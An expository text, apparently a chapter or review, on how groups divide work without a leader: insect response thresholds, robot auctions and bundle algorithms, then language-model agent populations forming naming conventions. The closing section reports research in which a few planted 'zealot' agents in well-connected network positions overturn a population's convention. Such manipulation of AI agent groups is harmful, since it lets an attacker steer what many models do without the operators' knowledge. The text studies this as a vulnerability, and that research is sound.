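Task allocation, unlike agreement, requires the members of a group to do different things. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, put the problem for teams of robots as the question "which robot should execute which task?" They classified its versions by three properties:

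- Each robot can do only one task at a time, or some robots can do several, such as patrolling a building while filming it.
- Each task needs one robot, or some tasks need several, such as lifting a heavy beam.
- The team can only assign robots to tasks for the present moment, or it knows enough about later tasks to plan ahead.

Together these give eight classes. In the simplest, each robot does one task, each task needs one robot, and the team assigns the tasks immediately. Each robot scores each task as the quality it expects to achieve minus the expected cost. The score is zero if the robot cannot do the task or the cost would exceed the quality. The best division has the highest total score. Operations researchers call finding it the optimal assignment problem, which they first studied for placing staff in jobs.

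Suppose robot 1 scores 10 on a near task and 9 on a far one, and robot 2 scores 8 and 1. Both do better at the near task. If robot 1 takes it because it has the higher score, robot 2 has to take the far one and the total is 11. If they swap tasks, the total is 17. Neither robot could work out the better assignment from its own scores.

Gerkey and Matarić's classification assumes that tasks are independent. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* criticizes it for not covering interrelated tasks, such as when one robot must clear a corridor before another can deliver through it. Gerkey and Matarić also considered only robots that cooperate deliberately, for example by bidding for tasks. They left out systems in which a division of work emerges from each member's reactions to its surroundings, and they considered such systems difficult or impossible to predict. Insect colonies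 seem to divide work through reactions of this kind.

### The response-threshold model

In 1996 Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg proposed a simple rule for insect workers. Each task gives off a signal that grows stronger as the task becomes more urgent, such as the odour of neglected brood. If s is the strength of this need and θ is a worker's response threshold, the worker takes up the task with probability

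s² / (s² + θ²).

A worker whose threshold equals the need takes up the task half the time. The table compares an eager worker with a reluctant one.

| Need s | Eager worker (θ = 2) | Reluctant worker (θ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

In each round, the need grows by a fixed amount δ, and each active worker reduces it by α. With n active workers, the need changes by δ − αn per round, so it stays level when n = δ/α. If fewer work, the need rises, which leads more workers to join.

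Suppose a colony has ten eager workers and ten reluctant ones, with the thresholds in the table. The need grows by 0.5 per round and each working ant reduces it by 0.1, so five ants have to work at any time to hold it steady. The need settles at about 1.9, where eager ants work 47 per cent of the time and reluctant ones 3 per cent.

If an experimenter removes the eager ants, hardly any ants are working at first and the need rises. After ten rounds the reluctant ants work 24 per cent of the time, after 20 rounds 36 per cent, and eventually 50 per cent, so on average five ants are working again. If the eager ants return, they reduce the need so quickly that after 15 rounds the reluctant ones work less than 5 per cent of the time. No ant has to notice that others have gone. But the colony is worse off without its eager workers, because the need settles at 10 instead of 1.9.

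### Removing workers from real colonies

The biologist Edward O. Wilson had already published removal experiments of this kind in 1984. Colonies of *Pheidole* ants have small workers (minors), which do most of the work, and large-headed ones (majors), which do much less. There are normally 3 to 20 minors per major. In three species, Wilson lowered this ratio below one to one. Within an hour the majors became 15 to 30 times as active and performed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many kinds of behaviour. They made up for at least three quarters of the minors' lost activity, and the colony continued to raise larvae to adulthood. When he restored the ratio, the majors returned to their previous behaviour about as quickly.

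The threshold model reproduces these results if majors have higher thresholds than minors. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because the modellers already had the results when they chose the thresholds. Wilson also found that majors turned away from minors near the brood but not elsewhere in the nest. Majors may therefore have taken over brood care because there were fewer minors to avoid, not because the larvae needed more care.

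Some colonies do not replace missing workers at all. McGregor, Uslu and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation*, studied Florida carpenter ants, which carry their brood to the warmest part of the nest. They built a nest floor with a warm strip that switched ends twice a day, and made pairs of 200-worker subcolonies from six colonies. They removed every ant that had carried brood that day from one subcolony in each pair, and an equal number of ants that had not carried brood from the other.

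After ten days of this, all six subcolonies that had lost their carriers had at least one session in which no ant moved any brood. By then they had lost 37 per cent of their workers on average. The other subcolonies kept moving brood and became faster. When the missing carriers returned, transport resumed at once, and 92 per cent of the ants carrying brood had done so before.

In the threshold model, a neglected task becomes more and more urgent until a worker responds. Brood kept at 23 degrees instead of 27 does not get colder over time, so the signal may have stayed too weak for the remaining ants to respond. Among other species, honeybee colonies replace both lost nurses and lost foragers, but McGregor and colleagues cite two ant species in which no ants replaced lost foragers.

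### How practice can create specialists

Fixed thresholds explain how a colony copes with a loss, but not where the differences between workers come from. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, let thresholds change with experience. A worker's threshold for a task falls at rate ξ while it does the task and rises at rate φ while it does not. If x is the share of time it spends on the task, the threshold falls when

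xξ > (1 − x)φ.

With the values used, ξ = 10 and φ = 1, a worker that spends more than one eleventh of its time on the task becomes more responsive to it and so does even more of it, while a worker that spends less becomes harder to recruit.

In a simulation of five identical workers and two tasks, all thresholds started at 500 on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Three workers came to spend about 55 per cent of their time on the first task and 5 per cent on the second. The other two spent about 80 per cent on the second and 5 per cent on the first. Each task therefore received the same amount of work, equal to about 1.75 workers working full time. In simulations of 100 workers, no specialists appeared if forgetting was too fast, and every worker became a specialist in both tasks if it was very slow.

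The model predicts that workers who replace absent specialists can keep the job after the specialists return, whereas with fixed thresholds they would always give it up. When the researchers removed the 50 specialists for one task from a simulated colony of 100, other workers took over if the absence lasted longer than 1,700 time units, but they kept the job after the specialists returned only if it lasted longer than 3,700. In a wasp species, replacements for lost water carriers appeared only after a delay, but either model could explain this. McGregor and colleagues returned specialists to their colonies, but nobody had replaced them, so the result does not test the prediction.

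### Do insects really have thresholds?

In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) tested fixed thresholds in 120 colonies of the clonal raider ant. Its workers reproduce asexually, so the researchers could control the genes, age and size of every ant. Each colony had 8 or 16 workers, either all of one kind or split evenly between two kinds. Cameras recorded how far each ant strayed from the nest, as a measure of how much it foraged.

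If two kinds of ant differ only in their thresholds for starting a task, they should behave less alike in a mixed colony, because the more responsive kind does the work before the other reacts. Ants of different sizes did behave less alike when mixed. Mixing ages made no detectable difference, and ants with different genes behaved more alike when mixed. The model could reproduce all three results once the kinds also differed in efficiency and their larvae differed in how much care they demanded. In the model, efficient ants work harder in a mixed colony to make up for inefficient nestmates. The researchers inferred these differences from the model's fit and did not measure them.

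Measured thresholds do not always predict a worker's job. *Reappraising Social Insect Behavior through Aversive Responsiveness and Learning* reports that guard bees responded only to the strongest electric shocks, although one would expect them to react to the mildest threats. Similarly, bees that collect nectar respond only to the most concentrated sugar solutions, while bees that collect pollen are more sensitive. In these cases, a high threshold may mean that a bee is selective rather than reluctant to do the job.

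Herman, Walton and Rueppell (2025), in *The Weak Worker Hypothesis*, suggest that the workers most vulnerable to a problem respond to it first. They blew hot air into two honeybee hives and collected the first 42 bees to start fanning, along with 41 that were not fanning. A day later they put all the bees in tubes in a water bath at 48 degrees, and the fanners died sooner. The researchers call the result preliminary and cannot completely rule out that fanning itself had weakened the bees.

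### Harvester ants and their encounters

The biologist Deborah Gordon has argued that ants can adjust their work without directly sensing the need for it. In her account, a harvester ant waiting in the nest decides whether to forage based on how often it meets other ants, especially foragers returning with food. When seeds are plentiful, foragers return sooner, so the waiting ants meet them more often and are more likely to go out. With 40 foragers outside, two return each minute if trips take 20 minutes, and four if trips take 10.

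In the threshold model, work reduces the signal that recruits workers, but here successful foragers draw out more foragers. The colony therefore sends more ants when food is easy to find, which may not be when its larvae are hungriest.

### Robots with thresholds

In Krieger and Billeter's *The call of duty* (2000), teams of up to 12 robots had to maintain their nest's energy store by collecting food. A robot used little energy while it rested in the nest, more when it moved, and most when it carried food. Each robot had its own threshold and left to forage when the store fell below it. The researchers gave the robots different thresholds because identical ones would make them all leave together.

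With three, six and nine robots, the store stayed stable and well above the lowest threshold, so the robot with that threshold was not needed. With 12 robots, the store fell steadily but never ran out. Teams of three and six did better than a single robot. Krieger, Billeter and Keller reported in *Ant-like task allocation and recruitment in cooperative robots* (2000) that the benefit of group work shrank as groups grew, most probably because the robots got in each other's way. When food lay in clusters, groups did better if robots could recruit one another to it.

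One remedy for crowding is to let the robots learn how many of them should forage. In the method Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg describe in *Self-Organised Task Allocation in a Group of Robots*, a robot becomes more likely to leave the nest after it has found something and less likely after it has failed. In *Division of Labour in a Group of Robots*, the same team found that some robots became regular foragers. The best retrievers were more likely to do so, although no robot compared itself with the others.

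More recent work applies similar rules to other problems. *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) cites a threshold-based swarm that learned to split a task into parts or have each robot do all of it, depending on how demanding the undivided task was. In *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation* (2026), an agent becomes active once a large enough share of its neighbours is active. This rule spreads foragers over an area with uneven resources, without any learning or bidding, until none would gain much by moving.

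### Are specialists better at their work?

Biologists have often assumed that division of labour helps insects because specialists become better at their jobs. Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, tested this in the rock ant. She marked all 1,142 workers in 11 colonies and filmed them carrying brood, collecting honey solution and dead flies, and gathering sand grains for a nest wall. She measured an ant's specialisation in a task as the share of its trips devoted to that task, and its efficiency as the average duration of its first two trips.

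Specialists were no faster than other ants at the first three tasks and were slower at collecting sand. The ants differed in speed, with brood trips taking from 100 to 4,363 seconds, but the fastest ants did not do most of the work. Specialists often did, whether or not they were fast. Starting a task sooner may reflect a low threshold, but it did not consistently predict an ant's speed either.

Trip time is an incomplete measure of performance. Specialists might carry larger loads or watch better for predators, although Dornhaus thought this was unlikely to offset such large differences in speed. The sand grains were all of similar size, so larger loads cannot explain the result for that task.

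Later studies found similar results. McGregor and colleagues found that ants that often carried brood were no faster at it than ants that rarely did. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* reports both differences in wasps. However, specialists can be better when their bodies differ from those of other workers. *Pheidole* majors, for example, win more fights than minors.

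Gordon discusses a similar case in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*. Leafcutter ants with heads 2.2 millimetres wide cut more leaf for their weight than smaller or larger ants, but nobody knows whether this affects the colony's growth. She argues that researchers have rarely tested the efficiency argument and have found little support for it. Dornhaus suggests that division of labour may still help by saving ants the time they would spend switching between tasks or walking between distant work sites.

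### Too many workers, too few, or the wrong ones

Threshold rules can make a group swing between too much work and too little. In the colony of 20 ants above, the workers checked the need so often that it changed little between checks. If they checked a tenth as often, the need would grow by 5 between checks and each working ant would reduce it by 1. The balance at 1.9 would be unstable, so the need would soon alternate between 0 and 5. No ants would work when the need was 0, and about 11 would work when it was 5, although five ants would be enough to offset the growth.

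Chance also affects how many workers take up a task, especially in small groups. If a task needs five workers and ten ants each take it up with probability one half, exactly five do so only 25 per cent of the time. If it needs 500 workers and 1,000 ants each take it up with the same probability, the number who do is almost always within 10 per cent of the target.

The formula includes need and reluctance but not skill, so a task may get the right number of workers but the wrong individuals. It also leaves out the effect of crowding. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* describes a method that assigns each additional robot to the task where it would add the most, which avoids sending robots where they would only get in the way. The method requires knowing how each task's performance changes with the number of robots, and a robot that responds only to local signals lacks that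 information. *Analysis of dynamic task allocation in multi-robot systems* notes that rules based only on local sensing are hard to design because engineers lack formal tools for analysing them.

When a task needs exactly one of two robots and both have the same threshold, the chance that exactly one takes it up is at most 50 per cent. If their thresholds are 2 and 10 and the need for the task is 5, that chance rises to 72 per cent, with a 17 per cent chance that both respond and an 11 per cent chance that neither does. To guarantee that exactly one responds, the robots would still have to communicate, for example by bidding for the task.

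## How can agents bid for tasks without an auctioneer?

Bidding lets robots make sure that exactly one of them takes each task, but somebody has to compare the bids. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a scheme for a network of computers in which any member can do this:

1. A computer with a task to hand out announces it to the others. The announcement describes the task briefly and states the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
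2. Each idle computer that meets the conditions ranks the tasks it has heard about and bids for one of them.
3. The announcer awards the task to the best bidder at the deadline, or earlier if a satisfactory bid arrives.

Smith tried this in a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic. Computers without sensors announced that they needed signals from their area. Just before the deadline, each sensor sent the nearest announcer a bid giving its position and instruments. Each announcer then chose a set of sensors that together covered its area.

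Smith calls the announcer the manager and the winner the contractor. The manager decides who does the task and monitors the work, so it is a leader for that task only. It may be a contractor for another task at the same time, and a contractor can split its own task and announce the parts. If a contractor fails, its manager detects this and announces the task again. The losing bidders are not told who won, so if the manager fails as well, no other computer can detect that the task still needs doing.

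### When the highest bid wins

Suppose robot 1 scores 10 on task A and 8 on task B, robot 2 scores 9 on A and 2 on B, and each robot can do one task. The best division gives B to robot 1 and A to robot 2, for a total of 17. If a manager announces A first and the highest bid wins, robot 1 takes A, robot 2 has to take B, and the total is 12.

Announcing B first would have led to a total of 17 points, but a manager that sees bids for only one task at a time cannot tell which order is better. The bids also leave out how much each robot would lose by doing the other task. Robot 1 would lose only 2 points by doing B instead of A, but robot 2 would lose 7.

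### Letting prices rise

The auction algorithm that Dimitri Bertsekas proposed in 1979 brings in this missing information through prices. In the version that Bertsekas describes in *Auction Algorithms*, every task can start at a price of zero, and a robot's gain from a task is its score minus the price. A robot without a task finds the task with the largest gain, v, and notes the second-largest gain, w. It takes the best task and raises its price by

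v − w + ε,

where ε is a small fixed amount. If another robot held the task, that robot loses it and has to bid again. The table shows the auction for the two robots with ε = 0.25.

| Round | Bidder | Gain from A | Gain from B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot 1 | 10 | 8 | Takes A and raises its price to 2.25 |
| 2 | Robot 2 | 6.75 | 2 | Takes A and raises its price to 7.25 |
| 3 | Robot 1 | 2.75 | 8 | Takes B and raises its price to 5.5 |

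Both robots now have a task and the total is 17. Robot 1 prefers A only while A's price is at most 2 above B's, so it gives up A once the price passes 2. Robot 2 would accept a price for A up to 7 above B's.

The extra amount ε keeps the auction from continuing forever. Suppose three robots each score 10 on A, 10 on B and 0 on C. When A and B have the same price, v − w is zero. Without ε, a robot could take A from another without raising its price, and the three could displace one another endlessly. With ε = 0.25, each bid raises a price by about 0.5. After about 40 bids, the prices of A and B are so high that one robot takes C instead.

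At the end of the auction, each robot's gain is within ε of the largest gain it could get at the final prices. Any other assignment of the n tasks to the n robots could therefore raise their total gain by at most nε. The total price would stay the same, because every task would still have one owner, so the auction's total score is within nε of the best possible. If all scores are whole numbers and nε is below 1, the total score is the best possible.

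A small ε makes the auction slow, since the number of rounds tends to be proportional to the largest score divided by ε, but a large ε can lead to a worse assignment. With ε = 6, robot 1's first bid would raise the price of A to 8. Robot 2 would then gain 1 from A and 2 from B, so it would take B, and the total would be 12 again.

### Keeping a price list without a centre

An early parallel version of the algorithm stored the prices in a memory that every bidder could read and change. Zavlanos, Spesivtsev and Pappas (2008), in *A Distributed Auction Algorithm for the Assignment Problem*, removed the shared memory. Each robot keeps its own list of the price and highest bidder for every task. In each round it compares its list with its neighbours' lists and adopts the highest price for each task. If another robot outbids it for its task, it chooses again and places a new bid.

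Prices never fall during the auction, so when two robots have different prices for a task, the higher one is more up to date. Suppose both robots in the example bid for A before hearing from each other. Robot 1 sets the price at 2.25 and robot 2 sets it at 7.25, and both hold A for one round. After they exchange lists, both have 7.25 as the price, and robot 1 moves to B.

Distant robots may bid too low for a while because their prices are out of date. Once a price stops changing, it reaches every robot in at most D rounds, where D is the number of links between the two robots farthest apart in the network. Zavlanos and colleagues proved that the auction still ends within nε of the best total, as long as the network stays connected. In the worst case, the number of rounds is of order Dn² times the range of the scores divided by ε.

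In simulations with up to 100 robots, the auction was slowest when the robots formed a line, which is also the slowest arrangement for averaging. With a large ε and direct links between all robots, the auction ran faster than the Hungarian algorithm, the standard central method for finding the best assignment, but with a small ε it was slower.

Adopting the highest price also lets one faulty robot do lasting damage. If it falsely reports a price of 1,000 for A, the others adopt that price and never bid for A again. Trimming extreme values, which protects averages against false reports, would not work well here because it would also discard valid winning bids.

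### Bidding for several tasks

In the auctions above each robot gets only one task. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm for robots that can queue several. The robots alternate between two phases:

1. Building a list. The robot works out how much each available task would add to its total score, trying the task at every position in its planned route. It considers only tasks for which this amount beats the highest bid it has heard. It adds the one worth the most, records the amount as its bid, and repeats this until its list is full or no task qualifies.
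2. Resolving conflicts. Neighbours tell each other the highest bid they have heard for each task, who made it, and how recent the information is. A robot that has been outbid drops that task and every task it added later, then goes back to building its list.

The lists usually overlap at first because the robots don't communicate while building them. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) applies the algorithm to satellites and notes that it still divides the tasks when agents have different information about the situation.

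Suppose each robot in the example may now take both tasks, and a task is worth half as much to a robot that does it second. Robot 1 bids 10 for A, then 4 for B. Robot 2 bids 9 for A, then 1 for B. When they exchange bids, robot 2 loses A and must also drop B, because its bid of 1 assumed that it would do A first. B alone is worth 2 to robot 2, which is less than robot 1's bid of 4. Robot 1 keeps both tasks for a total of 14, but the best possible total is still 17.

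Choi and colleagues proved that the total score is at least half of the best possible total if the robots' information is accurate and the scores meet a condition described below. The reason is easiest to see when each robot takes only one task. Each award uses up one robot and one task, so it can rule out at most two awards from the best division of tasks. Neither of those can be worth more than the award that ruled it out, because the more valuable award would have been made first.

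With one task each, the robots in the example score 12 out of a possible 17, or 71 per cent. The result can be close to half the best total. If robot 1 scored 10 on A and 9.9 on B, and robot 2 scored 9.9 on A and nothing on B, the algorithm would reach 10 when the best total is 19.8.

The algorithm also settles in at most D rounds for each task that the team can take on. Five robots in a line, with ten tasks available and up to three tasks each, need at most 4 × 10 = 40 rounds. Unlike in the auction with rising prices, this limit does not depend on the size of the scores.

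### When tasks are worth more together

Both guarantees require diminishing returns, meaning that adding tasks to a robot's list must never make another task more valuable to it. Many real tasks break this condition. For example, a long drive to a remote area may be worthwhile only if the robot can do two jobs there.

Suppose robot 1 scores 5 for A alone, 4 for B alone and 15 for both, and robot 2 scores 3 for A alone, 6 for B alone and 15 for both. Robot 1 first lists A with a bid of 5, then B with a bid of 10, because B adds 10 to its total. Robot 2 lists B with a bid of 6, then A with a bid of 9. Each robot loses the first task on its list to the other, so each drops both tasks. The robots then go through two other pairs of lists and return to the original pair, so they never settle on an allocation.

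In one remedy, called bid warping, a robot never bids more for a task than it bid for any task already on its list. Robot 1 then bids 5 for each task and robot 2 bids 6 for each, so robot 2 wins both, for a total of 15, the best possible. Warping stops the endless cycle, but the bids no longer match the tasks' real values, so the total is no longer guaranteed to be at least half the best possible.

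*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses warped bids for satellites because their scheduling scores do not always have diminishing returns. Also, if the satellites had waited for the algorithm's stopping condition, the schedule would not have been ready before the period it covered.

### When messages get lost

If robot 2 never hears robot 1's bid for A, both robots do A and nobody does B. Repeating messages makes this less likely. If each message has a 20 per cent chance of getting lost, sending it three times fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Robots also do not have to send messages in step. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, developed a version of the bundle algorithm for real-time use on networks where messages arrive at different times.

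Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared six leaderless methods in 112,500 simulations. Four robots had to visit ten targets between them on a 19-by-19 grid, and messages got lost independently, in bursts, or more often over longer distances. Driving and turning times came from a real test system.

In earlier tests on unreliable networks, the asynchronous bundle algorithm left some tasks with two owners and others with none. In Lott and Honary's tests, where the robots had to agree on how to divide the tasks before moving, the algorithm became less reliable as communication got worse. Two other methods stayed reliable under every condition tested. In one, each robot plans for itself and some of its teammates, and the robots then compare plans to remove conflicts. In the other, each robot collects every robot's costs and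 solves the whole assignment problem itself, so robots with the same information reach the same answer.

When communication was unreliable, the methods that best limited the longest route any robot had to travel did not use bidding. That route averaged 24.78 steps when each robot solved the assignment problem, and 24.49 steps when robots kept improving and exchanging complete team plans. With perfect communication, the first method needed a median of 4.88 milliseconds of computing to agree on a division of tasks, and the second needed 1.35 seconds.

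Bidding can still be useful when messages get lost. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, simulated four defenders of an area, with language models adjusting their bids. Across four network conditions, three of them unreliable, intruders got through in 15 per cent of runs when the defenders resolved conflicts by auction, and in 29 per cent when each defender simply took the task it had bid most for.

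### Joining and leaving groups

Some tasks need several robots, and a swarm often has many more robots than tasks. Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017) allocated tasks without bids in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*. Each robot joins the group working on whichever task it would gain most from, given how many others are already there, and moves if it finds a better group. The process ends when no robot would gain by moving alone, which game theorists call a Nash stable state.

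A game is hedonic if each player cares only about the group it belongs to. *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents* (2010) used such a game to match agents with tasks.

Suppose the two robots from the original example may share a task, but each then gets only half its score for it. Robot 1 joins A and gains 10. Robot 2 would gain 4.5 by sharing A and only 2 from B, so it joins A too. Robot 1's gain falls to 5, so it moves to B for 8. Neither robot can now gain by moving, and the total is 17. The result depends on how much a robot gets from a shared task. If robot 2 got only 1 from sharing A, it would choose B, and the total would remain at 12.

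Jang and colleagues proved that the process always ends if no robot prefers a larger group to a smaller one at the same task, which is realistic when robots get in each other's way. When a new robot joins a settled swarm, it may cause a member of the group it joins to leave, which may cause another to leave elsewhere, and so on. A robot that pushes another out doesn't have to move again, so each new robot causes at most as many moves as there are robots in the swarm at that point. The total for n robots is therefore at most n(n + 1)/2 moves. With 320 robots the limit is 51,360, but three simulated swarms of that size needed 1,295 to 1,380 moves.

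Each robot keeps a full record of which robots are in each group, so no coordinator is needed. Whenever a robot changes group, it adds one to a counter in its record and attaches a new random number. Robots broadcast their records, and each adopts the one with the highest counter, using the random number to break ties. Many simultaneous changes are therefore lost, but all robots eventually have the same record. Simulated swarms still settled, though more slowly, when a random 80 per cent of the robots could neither decide nor communicate at each step.

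If a group's total reward never falls when it gains a member, the method achieves at least half of the best possible total. With 12 robots and three tasks, there are about 17 million possible divisions if some robots may stay idle, so Jang and colleagues could find the best one by trying them all. In 100 simulated cases for each of two kinds of reward, the method's total was close to the best almost every time. In larger cases, where trying every division would take too long, the guaranteed minimum they calculated averaged at least 60 to 70 per cent of the best total.

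The rule that robots prefer smaller groups fails when a task needs a minimum number of robots, such as lifting a heavy beam. Jang and colleagues handled this by giving such a task an artificially high value until enough robots have joined. The bundle algorithm needs a similar change, and the survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version for tasks that need more than one agent.

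### How the methods compare

In the table below, n is the number of robots and D is the number of links between the two robots farthest apart. The running times are upper limits on the number of rounds the robots need, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Total in the two-robot example | Guaranteed total | What it requires | Longest running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising prices | 17 | Within nε of the best | One task per robot | Dn² × (range of scores / ε) |
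| Bundle algorithm | 12 with one task each | Half the best | Diminishing returns | D × number of tasks the team can take on |
| Joining groups | 17 if sharing halves the scores | Half the best, if a group's total never falls as it grows | Robots do not prefer larger groups | Dn² |

The guarantees are only a minimum, so they do not show which method works best in practice. *MATE-BT* (2026) compared four methods for assigning five firefighting ground vehicles to fires. Two vehicles put out a fire twice as fast as one. The table shows the average time each method took to finish.

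| Method | 25 scattered fires | 25 clustered fires | Fires arriving in batches | Large fires that reward cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction with one task per vehicle | 103.5 | 90.4 | 178.3 | 87.0 |
| Each vehicle solves the assignment problem | 102.9 | 93.6 | 155.8 | 85.9 |
| Bundle algorithm | 101.1 | 83.7 | 181.5 | 87.0 |
| Joining groups | 103.9 | 105.9 | 227.2 | 60.1 |

For scattered fires, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Joining groups was much faster when vehicles gained from cooperating on a fire, but the vehicles drove farthest with this method in every case because whole groups moved from fire to fire. The bundle algorithm did best with clustered fires, possibly because a vehicle could plan a route through several nearby ones.

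### What a central planner would gain

A central planner with accurate scores and enough computing time can find the division of tasks with the best total. Without a planner, agents using the bundle algorithm are guaranteed only half of that total. The bundle algorithm also treats tasks as independent, so in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), robots bid for groups of nearby tasks instead. A robot can claim a group that nobody holds, take part of a group, or contest one that another robot holds. The robots then resolve conflicting bids by exchanging messages, without a central planner.

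A central planner also needs fewer messages in the simplest case. If five robots can all reach each other and one of them does the planning, the other four send it their scores and it sends four assignments back, eight messages in all. With ten tasks, the bundle algorithm could need up to ten rounds of five broadcasts, or 50. If the robots form a line with the planner at one end, they have to relay messages, so central planning takes 20 transmissions and the bundle algorithm could need up to 200.

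Engineers have therefore tried to make the robots send fewer messages. In simulations for *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025), robots that broadcast only when they had something to report sent up to 52 per cent fewer messages than with the standard bundle algorithm, and travelled the same distance on average. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes another event-triggered version of the algorithm, and identifies tasks that appear or change during a mission as a primary difficulty. Lost messages may do more harm under this approach, because a robot that broadcasts only changes does not automatically resend a message that failed to arrive.

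The comparison changes when scores depend on combinations of tasks. A robot that can take up to three of ten tasks, in any order, has 820 possible routes. The planner would need either the scores for all these routes from every robot or a good model of each robot. With the bundle algorithm, a robot building a list from scratch has to test only 52 routes, and it does so on board.

*Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) combines the two approaches. Each robot quickly estimates the cost of many combinations of tasks and calculates accurate costs for only a few. A central program then assigns the combinations to robots. The robots do not have to share how they calculate their costs, but they depend on the central program to prevent two robots from doing the same task.

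## Can language-model agents reach agreement without a leader?

A robot that follows the voter model always copies a random neighbour, and because this rule is fixed, mathematicians can prove how a group of such robots will behave. A language-model agent has no fixed rule. Its designer writes a prompt that describes the situation and usually lists the agent's recent interactions, and a large language model, a program trained to predict text, produces the reply. The model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Researchers can't work out these probabilities from the prompt alone, so they have to measure them, and the results may not apply to another model or wording.

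### Conventions among copies of one model

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one model play a version of the naming game. In each interaction, two random agents each picked a name from the same ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Under the rules in the prompt, an agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt also listed the agent's last five interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a group, so the agents had no instruction to reach group-wide agreement.

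The agents reached agreement without a leader with all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama). With three of the models, the whole group was using the same letter within 15 rounds of 24 interactions each. Groups of 200 also agreed, in about as many rounds.

In the ordinary naming game every word is equally likely to win, but here some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Sometimes the winner was the letter most agents started with. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most started with A, and the groups settled on it.

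A group could also favour a letter that its members did not favour individually. In a test with Llama 3.1 and only two letters, Q and M, agents with empty memories chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is too close to half to count as a bias. The groups still leaned towards M, because agents treated the letters differently once they had a history. After a match, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's. After two mismatches in a row, however, agents favoured M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time overall, which produced more matches on M and so reinforced it. Testing individual agents without a history would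 not reveal this bias.

### How few committed agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that already agreed on a letter and added zealots, agents that always played the rival letter. In the voter model, one unopposed zealot eventually converts everyone. These agents remembered several successful interactions, so the zealots needed to make up a minimum share of the group to convert the rest. That share was 2 per cent with Llama 3, or one agent in 48, and as high as 67 per cent with Llama 2. In a similar experiment with people, about 25 per cent was enough. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any zealots.

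Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied up to 100,000 agents connected in networks. Querying a model for every interaction would have cost too much, so they drew the agents' choices from tables in an earlier study, which had measured how often four models chose each word for every possible memory. An agent that remembers five interactions with two possible words has only 4⁵ = 1,024 different full memories, because each interaction has four possible outcomes. The four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old.

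In networks of 10,000 agents where a few had many neighbours, the median share of zealots needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they were the best-connected agents, 16 per cent if they were random agents and 35 per cent if they were the least connected. An attacker could therefore overturn a convention by placing a few persistent agents in well-connected positions, without breaking into any existing agent. However, the share needed varied widely between word pairs. Some conventions collapsed without any zealots, and a few held until nearly every agent was a zealot.

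Tests in which every agent can meet every other may overstate how robust a convention is. With Microsoft's Phi-4, randomly placed zealots typically had to make up 26 to 29 per cent of such a group to overturn a convention, but only 10 to 13 per cent when each agent had four neighbours. Llama 3.1's stronger conventions, however, were harder to overturn in the four-neighbour network.

### Network shape, memory and temperature

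Sparse networks mostly slowed agreement. In the most extreme case, agents with four neighbours each took 12 times as long to agree as a well-mixed group. The slowdown nearly disappeared as agents gained more neighbours.

The network connecting the agents could also change the outcome. When 10,000 GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", well-mixed groups always settled on "she", but 95 per cent of groups with four neighbours per agent settled on "he". When choosing between "young" and "old", Llama groups of 1,000 or more never agreed if they were well mixed, but always did if each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, these groups again failed to agree. The agents therefore needed repeated contact with the same partners, which lets local agreement build up before it spreads.

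In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied both memory length and network shape in 432 runs with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three neighbours. Longer memories left more competing names in use at the end. In networks with short paths between agents, partners chose the same name 99.6 per cent of the time by the end of a run if they remembered two interactions, and 85.2 per cent if they remembered ten. An agent with a long memory holds on to names that its neighbours have already dropped.

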